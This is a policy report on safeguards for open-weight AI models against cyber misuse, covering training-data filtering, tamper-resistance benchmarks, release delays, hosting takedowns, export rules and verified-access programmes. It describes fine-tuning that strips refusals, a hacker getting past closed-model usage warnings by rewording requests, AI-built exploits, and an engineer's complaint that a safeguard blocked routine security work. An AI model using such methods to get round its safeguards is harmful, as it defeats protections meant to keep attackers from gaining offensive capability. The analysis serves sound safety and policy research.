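Some safeguards do not depend on knowing who uses a model. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train refusals that are harder to remove, and test or delay a release. Once the weights are public, a hosting site can decide which copies to carry.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Removing refusals takes little fine-tuning because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model's weights. If a model had never learned a dangerous subject, removing its refusals would not be enough. An attacker would also have to find data on the subject and train the model on it, which takes far more data than removing refusals.

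In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models learned from ordinary text and others from text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The researchers first ran a quick keyword search over hundreds of millions of documents, which cleared more than 90 per cent of them. A small AI classifier could then read the rest and put the harmless ones back, using less than 1 per cent of the computing that training required. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search caught, which was about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage.

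The researchers measured the effect with a multiple-choice exam on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a weapon would need. The filtered models scored much lower on this exam, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When they tried to teach the models the missing biology, the filtering withstood up to 10,000 weight updates on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Safeguards that developers add after the main training lasted less than a tenth as long. Refusals are even easier to remove, since six updates were enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat give harmful answers to most requests.

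Filtered models could still use the relevant information when the researchers supplied it along with a question, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics, gave some protection against this. But no defence the researchers tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half of the exam questions correctly. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained in its training text.

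O'Brien and colleagues say that the method could work in other fields, but cybersecurity is a poor fit. A programmer has to understand how memory errors happen to avoid them, and an attacker uses the same understanding to exploit them. Bug reports, security manuals and notes on software fixes teach both secure programming and attack. A filter strict enough to remove attack knowledge would probably leave a model that writes less secure code and is worse at finding its own errors.

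Models also learn hacking by practising it, as GLM-5.3 did, and no text filter prevents that. The ability to use supplied text also matters more in cybersecurity, because an attacker's model can usually read the target's code or documentation. A developer could still remove narrow material, such as collections of working malware, from the training data without much harm to the model's ordinary programming ability. This might slow down a weak model, but a model that can write new attack code doesn't depend much on remembering old examples.

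### Training refusals that last

If the knowledge has to stay, the developer can try to make the refusals harder to remove. Researchers call this tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard inside a model survives fine-tuning or editing of the weights. The aim is a set of weights θ that stays safe whatever an attacker does to it:

choose θ to minimise the largest H(A(θ)) over all attacks A, while keeping U(θ) high

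Here A(θ) is the model after attack A, H measures how harmful its answers are, and U measures how useful the model is before the attack. One defence, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. However, the developer can simulate only some attacks, and an attacker can use a different one.

Until recently it was hard to say which defences worked, because each team tested its own against different attacks. Casper and colleagues noticed that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning updates, while outside testers usually break the best ones within several hundred. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues therefore tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench* (2026). Two of the nine were fine-tuning on harmless data.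 For almost every pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 variations and kept the most damaging one, as a patient attacker would.

They scored the harmfulness of each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original exam score. Without that condition, the results would have overstated the danger. One version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful after fine-tuning, but its exam score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent, so its harmful answers were probably of little use.

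Even with this condition, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size did not help in a small additional test, where the same type of attack took Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83.

The defences did little better. Hossain and colleagues tested seven of them on three models each, using the settings each defence's inventors recommended. TAR was slightly more effective than the others. On one Llama model it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended harmfulness score on the two models that already had safety training. CTRL and T-Vaccine were the worst choices for a developer. On the Llama models they cut the exam score from around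 0.4 to below 0.1, and harmfulness after an attack still averaged at least 0.70.

TAR's small lead may not be worth having either. The researchers also tested a Llama model that TAR's inventors had hardened and published. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but even before any attack it scored only 0.18 on the exam, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format.

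Some defences helped against a weaker attack that used less training and only a small share of harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. CRL also reduced the average damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Tamper resistance may therefore help an honest company adapt a model without accidentally losing its refusals. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences the researchers tuned brought harmfulness below 0.82.

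In May 2026, other researchers also found that simple attacks defeat published defences.

The University of Waterloo announced the TamperBench study under the headline *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. That headline needs some qualification, because the 21 models include five hardened versions of a single Llama model, and none has more than eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models of 2026. The result probably holds for larger models too, given how cheaply researchers removed the guardrails from Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3, but TamperBench is not the best evidence for that. Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor who worked on the study, said the weaknesses may not be unique to open models.

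Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make a model refuse, so their results do not count against filtering the training data. They also did not check the 10,000 updates that O'Brien and colleagues report. Outsiders have often broken defences that looked strong in their inventors' tests, so independent researchers need to try to beat that figure.

### Testing and delaying a release

A developer of a capable open model should assume that someone will remove its guardrails, and should test for that worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The test is most useful before publication, when the developer can still keep the weights private, retrain the model or publish a weaker one.

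Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3 left little time for work on safeguards. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, Axios reported. According to the German site KIberblick, the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned, and the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

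Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights get the training but not the screening and monitoring systems. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 for others can add its own filter. One candidate is Shieldstral, which The Next Web describes as a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 without the trained refusals were online within days.

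Despite the delay, the public had no outside assessment of GLM-5.3 before its weights came out. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days later. The findings could still warn defenders, but they came too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

Defenders got some benefit from the two weeks. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave trusted partners early access and launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. People who maintained software could therefore use the model to look for weaknesses before attackers had their own copies. This probably mattered most to small companies and volunteer programmers, because organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview had been able to use a model of similar strength since the spring.

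A two-week delay would add only 7 to 12 per cent to the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI measured between closed and open models. It is also short compared with the time repairs take. Suppose a partner finds a flaw on the first day, the program's maintainers need ten days to write and test a fix, and the average user installs it a month later. When the weights come out on day 14, the fix exists, but most users haven't installed it yet.

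A longer delay would help more, but only if defenders used the extra time and no rival published an equally capable model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's restrictions as temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

### What hosting sites remove

After release, a hosting site can still make dangerous copies harder to find. Hugging Face has a written policy that, according to a Taiwanese news report, bans developing or distributing models meant to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

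In early October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same publisher, with labels such as "unrestricted", stayed up. The advertised purpose may explain the difference. A ban on models meant for attacks clearly covers a model marketed for them, but it less clearly covers a general-purpose model that doesn't refuse requests, which a researcher might also want.

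A site can easily apply a rule about purpose when a model's description is boastful, but it is hard to judge purpose from the weights themselves. Two copies of a stripped model can have identical abilities and very different descriptions, and a publisher whose page is removed can write a more careful one. The site could instead judge models by their abilities, for example by removing any stripped model above a certain level of cyber ability. It would then have to test thousands of uploads, many of them near-copies of each other, and it would also remove models that security teams and safety researchers use.

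Stokel-Walker questions how Hugging Face is following its own policy and thinks the question is more urgent since Nvidia bought the company. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that run AI models, so it has a commercial reason to want many models in circulation. It would not necessarily oppose removing the most dangerous ones, which are a tiny share of those on the site.

何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits of stripped models do not outweigh the risks. Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Both claims are hard to check because download counts do not show what people do with the files. Arditi would like researchers to look for a way to let users customise a model without removing nearly all of its limits. This is difficult with open weights because a user who can change some of the limits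 can usually change the rest, a problem that Hossain and colleagues measured.

Because copies that people have already downloaded survive a takedown, removing a model early helps more than removing it late.

### Whether to restrict release at all

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and counts more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

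The letter's signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses. They also warn against relying on a few closed models, which outsiders cannot inspect and intruders could steal. Much of the letter is about competition and cost, and many signatories would profit from cheap, widely available models. CrowdStrike signed, although its chief executive later criticised models stripped of their guardrails. The two positions are compatible if a company wants open models in general but worries about some modified copies.

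The weakest part of the letter is its call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". An attack may be what demonstrates the harm, and by then nobody can withdraw a model whose weights have been published. The rule is sensible for products that their makers can recall.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*, partly because of reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposes such a ban. He argues that law-abiding American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but would exempt weaker ones, such as those from universities and start-ups. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports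 to China and action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale.

Amodei disputes the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders and thinks it at least as likely to favour attackers. He gives the example of biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. The example is strong, but it does not settle the question for software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

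The testing proposal leaves open what should happen when an open model fails. A closed model's developer can add filters, restrict access and test again. But if the test for an open model includes removing its refusals, as it should, the only known way to reliably turn a failure into a pass is to make the model less capable. Mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models, depending on where the government set the limit. Amodei mentions early research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as a possible solution. He also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, including in China. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if strict tests kept open rivals off the market, though its own models would face the tests too.

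*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, supporting openness where society can manage the risks, along with investment in the public bodies that would have to monitor and respond to misuse. The position is reasonable as a principle, but the paper gives no number for how capable a model can be before the risks become unmanageable.

Others think the argument over release distracts from the most important work, fixing software. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren writes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their own systems and those of companies. He cites a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, only ten of the hacker's requests led to a warning about the usage policy, and the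 hacker got past those warnings by rewording the requests. The hacker had modest skills, so the case is good evidence that closed models' guardrails were weak at the time. It is weaker evidence that restricting access is pointless, because a provider that had noticed the attacks could have closed the account.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds reasons to think defenders could win if both sides have strong AI. Defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, control the software that attackers try to break, and can check code before they release it. Saxe also points out that AI has been able to write persuasive scam messages for several years without transforming crime. He wants American developers to publish more open models and to offer strong cyber abilities widely in closed ones, with monitoring to catch abuse.

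Checking code before release is the strongest of these points, because a flaw that never reaches users needs no fix. Software already in use is harder to protect, because attackers can work from a published fix until users install it:

window of exposure = time until the user installs the fix − time until an attacker has a working exploit

If users take 30 days to install a fix and an expert needs 25 days to build the exploit, attackers have a window of five days. If a model builds the exploit in one day, the window grows to 29 days, and users would have to install fixes within six days to be as safe as before.

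AI has already shortened the time an attacker needs to write an exploit. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, and without the source code, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker still has to find a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to require the scarcest skills, and GLM-5.3, whose weights are published, now has similar abilities.

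Finding more flaws can therefore temporarily increase the danger, because each fix creates a new period of risk for users who are slow to install it. Lambert has become more cautious for related reasons. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. After the disclosures of October 2026, he still thought people had exaggerated the danger, but he expected that the software industry would have to make a costly change in how it works. He cites a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a file-stealing web page that worked against Firefox, and notes that a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

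Delaying a capable model's release and installing fixes faster both shorten the time attackers have to exploit unpatched software, so governments can do both. Faster installation works against every attacker, whatever model they use, and keeps working after the weights are public. It is easiest for products such as browsers, which can update themselves. Hospital equipment and factory controllers often need a planned shutdown before anyone can change their software, and their owners would gain little from a two-week delay in a model's release.

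## How customer checks work and where they are applied

A company can check customers only where it deals with them directly, for example when they submit training data, rent a machine, send requests to a hosted model or download a file. At most of these points the checks are voluntary, and the company can tighten or drop them. The US laws in force that apply here are mainly sanctions and export controls, which depend on who the customer is and where it is based, not on what it does to a model's refusals. Proposals from 2023 and 2024 include broader duties for cloud providers.

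### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service is better placed than any other company to notice someone removing a model's guardrails, because it receives the training examples, runs the training and can test the finished model. Services such as Tinker largely decide for themselves how much of this checking to do.

Tinker is a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company founded in 2025 by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Customers supply the examples and a short training program, and Tinker runs the job on the company's machines using LoRA. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reports that the service began as a closed beta with a waiting list, and that the company vetted users at that stage. Two months later, Thinking Machines made Tinker generally available, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its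 Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). It added Kimi K2 at the same time, so customers could fine-tune a trillion-weight model without owning the hardware.

Thinking Machines Lab's current *Service Terms of Use*, dated January 2026, require each user to have an account with accurate details and the customer to have a way to pay. The customer also confirms that it is not on a US, EU or UK sanctions list, that no listed party owns half of it or more, and that it is not in a country under comprehensive sanctions. The terms do not require a passport or any other identity document.

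Thinking Machines' terms cover identification, the first step in a bank's customer checks, but leave verification to the company. Sanctions law applies to the company whatever its customers declare, so it has a reason to check some of them. Card payments also provide a little verification, because a card can usually be traced to a bank that has checked its holder.

Thinking Machines reserves the right to monitor customers' use and content, by software or by hand, but does not promise to do so. It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the use poses a security risk, breaks its acceptable-use policy or could be fraudulent. The policy bans illegal and harmful uses in broad terms, as well as hiding one's identity and selling access keys without permission. It does not explicitly ban removing a model's refusals, so a customer who did that for lawful security research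 would probably be within the rules.

These powers are most useful before the customer has the finished model. The terms allow customers to download open models they have modified, and Thinking Machines cannot see what they do with the weights afterwards. Suspending an account would prevent another training job but would not affect a model the customer had already downloaded. A customer whose contract ends normally gets 30 days to retrieve stored weights. One expelled for a breach has no such guarantee, but this penalty only works if the company notices the breach before the customer downloads the model.

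Removing refusals takes so little training that a fine-tuning service may have little time to notice it. Screening the training examples would not catch every case, so a service that wanted to prevent guardrail removal would have to test each modified model before handing over the weights. It would also have to decide what to do when an honest customer's model failed the test, and knowing who the customer is would help. For example, it might release a model with weakened guardrails to a known security firm but not to an account opened that morning.

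A service that fine-tunes closed models has more time to act because it keeps the weights. It can test the customer's version later, monitor its use, and withdraw it if necessary.

### Cloud providers and the proposals of 2023 and 2024

A cloud provider usually sees less than a fine-tuning service. It knows who pays, which machines the customer rents and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. But customers run their own software on those machines, so guardrail removal looks much like any other computing job unless the provider inspects the contents. The provider is more likely to notice a failed payment, an unusually large order or a complaint that someone is using a rented machine for an attack, and it can then switch the machine off.

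Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require computing providers to run KYC checks on their largest AI customers. The government would set a computing threshold high enough to exempt most businesses and researchers, and adjust it as the technology changed. For customers above the threshold, providers would verify identities, keep records and report those who were high-risk. Officials would then know who was developing the most advanced models, and could restrict one dangerous customer without banning chip sales to a whole country. Egan and Heim also wanted the United States to seek similar rules abroad, since customers could otherwise move to a foreign provider.

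The proposal was designed to oversee the training of new frontier models, which takes vastly more computing than removing refusals from a finished one. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for a modern AI chip, the 2,200 GPU-hours that Anthropic spent on stripping GLM-5.3 come to

2,200 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ operations

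President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI initially set the threshold for reporting large training runs at 10²⁶ operations, about 30,000 times as many as Anthropic's job used. A threshold low enough to cover a job like that would also cover a great many ordinary fine-tuning jobs, which would defeat its purpose.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to make sure that foreign firms reselling their services did the same. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. It covered "infrastructure as a service", which means rented computing, storage or networks on which customers run software of their choice. Providers would have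 had to collect details including customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses they used to connect.

This identity check had no minimum amount of computing, so it would have applied even to a foreign customer who rented eight GPUs for an afternoon. It did not cover American customers, but providers would have needed a way to tell which customers were American. A separate duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks applied only to very large training runs.

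The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the rule, and a proposed rule is not binding. If the identity check had been in force, it would have given investigators a name to start from after an attack that used a rented American server, but it would not have shown the provider that a customer was removing a model's guardrails.

### The chip-access rule of November 2026

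The US government has a rule in force on rented AI computing, but it is meant to keep advanced computing power from China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, put it into effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency takes public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

Before then, American export law restricted the sale of advanced chips abroad but not remote access to them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in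 a data centre in another country. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on shipping the hardware.

The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in Beijing would therefore count as a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their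 indirect ownership and control.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that roughly multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

This rule's threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 per chip. Eight H100s, a common size for one AI server, come to about 1 per cent of that. At Anthropic's pace, eight could remove the guardrails from GLM-5.3 in eleven and a half days. A Chinese company could therefore rent eight H100s abroad and do this while staying far below the threshold.

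The rule makes it hard to avoid the threshold by spreading work across buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that data centres count together if they share resources and balance their work as a single system. A data centre may also need a licence if it bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. One that was already doing so when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". The firm says some of the agency's statements about whether such earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

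The rule leaves out much of what might matter for misuse. It does not cover American or European companies, however many chips they rent, or private individuals who rent a few. It also exempts the commercial recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. For the customers it does cover, the licence depends on the amount of computing and where the customer is headquartered, so a company that removes a model's guardrails needs no more permission than one that trains a translation tool on the same number of chips.

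The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, but only if developers kept those weights private, so it would not have restricted downloads of open-weight models.

Customer checks have also become a condition for selling some chips directly to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a rule in force since 15 January 2026 lets officials consider exports of these chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, which include having KYC checks and safeguards on remote access. As with the November rule, the government wants to know which organisation ends up using the chips.

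### Companies that run models for customers

A company that hosts a model can see more than a cloud provider that only rents out machines. Like the developer of a closed model, it can monitor requests and close an account that sends thousands of suspicious ones. The host also chooses which models to offer, so it could refuse to carry models whose guardrails have been removed, or offer them only to customers it has identified.

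Companies set most customer checks themselves, and their practices vary widely. Thinking Machines fine-tunes and hosts models under the same terms, which give it a right to monitor and don't require identity documents. Abliteration AI hosts models whose refusals have already been removed, and advertises that it retains no data by default. A host that keeps no record of requests could still block one as it arrives, but would have trouble recognising an attack spread over several days.

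The November 2026 rule concerns computing that a data centre provides "to or for" Chinese corporate customers, so it may apply to a very large host that has such customers. An ordinary subscriber who asks a hosted model for help with an exploit is far outside the rule's scope.

A model's licence can put a further obligation on the host. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, makes a company that offers the lab's models to others responsible for what those users do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. This much looser licence lets anyone use, change and resell the models as long as they keep the copyright notice. A host of either model has no duty to Z.ai to supervise its users, though criminal law and sanctions still apply.

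### Conditions on a download page

A developer can ask people to accept conditions before they download weights. The Thinking Machines policy takes effect as soon as someone accesses, downloads or uses the lab's models. It forbids using them to create cyberweapons or malicious code, or to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids. It also forbids removing the models' built-in protections to do something else the policy prohibits. A researcher who removed a model's refusals in order to measure the safety gap would not clearly break that clause, because the research itself is not a prohibited use.

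Accepting a policy this way does not identify the user. Hugging Face also lets publishers gate a model, so users must log in, share their contact details and sometimes answer questions before downloading it. The publisher can approve requests automatically or read each one. Even a careful publisher usually learns only a username, an email address and whatever the applicant chooses to write, which is much less than a bank knows about someone with a small savings account.

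The publisher can reject an applicant or refuse to let a known offender download the next version. After a download, it has to rely on the contract, which gives it grounds to sue a company that breaks the conditions or to ask a hosting site to remove a modified copy. This deters a business with a reputation and money to lose, but not a criminal who accepted the conditions using a throwaway email address.

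### Verified access to closed models

Identity checks are much stricter for the advanced cyber abilities of closed models. A defender's request can look just like an attacker's, as Hugging Face's security team found during its investigation. A verified-access programme tries to tell them apart by checking the person or organisation making the request. If they pass, the model refuses fewer of their requests.

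Know-your-customer programmes apply only to closed models. Approval changes how Claude or GPT responds to a customer, but has no effect on GLM-5.3 or any other downloadable model. Someone who fails the check can still get an open-weight model, including one whose refusals have been removed.

The two largest programmes are Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access. Each company sets its own rules and can change or withdraw access. Anthropic had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when it introduced three.

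| Programme and level | Who can apply | Main uses | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | No set target |
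| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, research on flaws | None given |

Both companies ask for more evidence as the work becomes more dangerous. Both also let a lone researcher apply for the lowest level but keep the higher ones for organisations.

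### What applicants have to prove

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they want to do.

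Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access for evidence of their profession, because a passport shows who someone is but not whether a bank has hired them to break into its network. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a real security programme, for example through a recognised security certificate or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It must also prove its skill, for example with professional certifications, public research or a test report with the confidential parts removed.

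A firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of a job from the past 12 months. These requirements would make a convincing front company slow to set up, but they also burden genuine firms in their first year.

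Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, since most operators can do their defensive work with the lowest level of access.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added levels later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since April 2025, it had already asked organisations for a government ID before giving them certain advanced abilities on its developer platform. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to open many accounts.

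Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be at least 18. They go through a government ID check and a KYC check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present when signing in. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Organisations go through a separate process that may cover their security abilities, planned work and trustworthiness.

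The security key protects against stolen accounts, a weakness of any identity check. OpenAI verifies a person once, but afterwards it sees only an account. Without the key, a criminal who stole a verified researcher's password would get the researcher's access without facing the check. Anthropic guards against the same problem by making approved organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, its lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require sign-in methods that resist phishing.

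A company's own verification process can also fail. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and invited the affected people to apply again. It has not explained the fault. Some of those accounts may have got access without completing the proper checks, which would explain why their owners had to reapply.

### What approval allows

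Neither programme removes every refusal. At all three levels of its programme, Anthropic prohibits extortion, the mass destruction of data, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It relaxes only its cyber safeguards, so approved users get no extra help with biology.

OpenAI also varies access by model. Organisations in Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and organisations must use it from internet addresses they have registered. Even after approval, reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular staff or projects, and users then have to switch them on for their requests.

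Both companies restrict approved customers to internal work unless those customers get separate permission. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients can apply to Anthropic to run a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model and give clients only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let a firm's clients write their own requests. OpenAI prohibits reselling or passing on access under Daybreak, and directs firms that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

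Without these restrictions, one approved firm could pass its access to any number of people the developer had never checked. The attacker in the South Korean bank case probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, the kind of arrangement both programmes ban.

### Records of what members do

Customer checks continue after approval, as they do at a bank. Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in its programme so that it can look for misuse. For example, if a testing firm is approved on the basis of its work for hospitals and one of its accounts then starts probing a foreign ministry, the change could stand out in the records even if no single request looks suspicious.

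The main exception to this requirement is for organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. They can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. A project that already has zero retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

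A hosting company's software can limit which customers can join the programme. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review requests flagged by its automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to Claude, does not support that review yet, so its customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention.

In *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, OpenAI says its customer checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it relies on other cyber safeguards alongside them. The company argues that knowing more about its users lets it offer riskier abilities to more defenders than it otherwise could.

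### The burden on honest users

Vetting takes time and discourages some of the people it is meant to help. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to handing over an ID and waiting days for a possible refusal, and instead used a copy of GLM-5.3 hosted in the EU. That model confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked that the fix worked.

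The engineer also complains that joining means giving up any exemption from data retention. That is not always true, because Anthropic lets some organisations keep theirs, but a small business without an exemption would have to accept retention. The rest of the complaint is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says that developers don't need the programme for everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known problems, yet this engineer was doing something close to that. The lowest level is also meant for people who regularly do security work, which may not describe a programmer who checks for flaws a few times a year. Even the two-day target is a long wait for such a programmer to make a one-line repair.

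## What customer checks cannot stop, and what they still do

A KYC check can prevent someone from removing a model's guardrails only if five conditions hold at once. First, the person must need a company that checks its customers. Second, the company must be able to notice the fine-tuning job. Third, knowing who the customer is must reveal something about what they intend. Fourth, the customer's identity must be genuine, and the rules must apply wherever the company operates. Fifth, the company must be able to recognise harmful training. Each assumption can be reasonably defended but fails in some cases.

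### Removal without a provider

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody checks a person who runs a model on their own computer, and cloud providers' records don't cover that computer.

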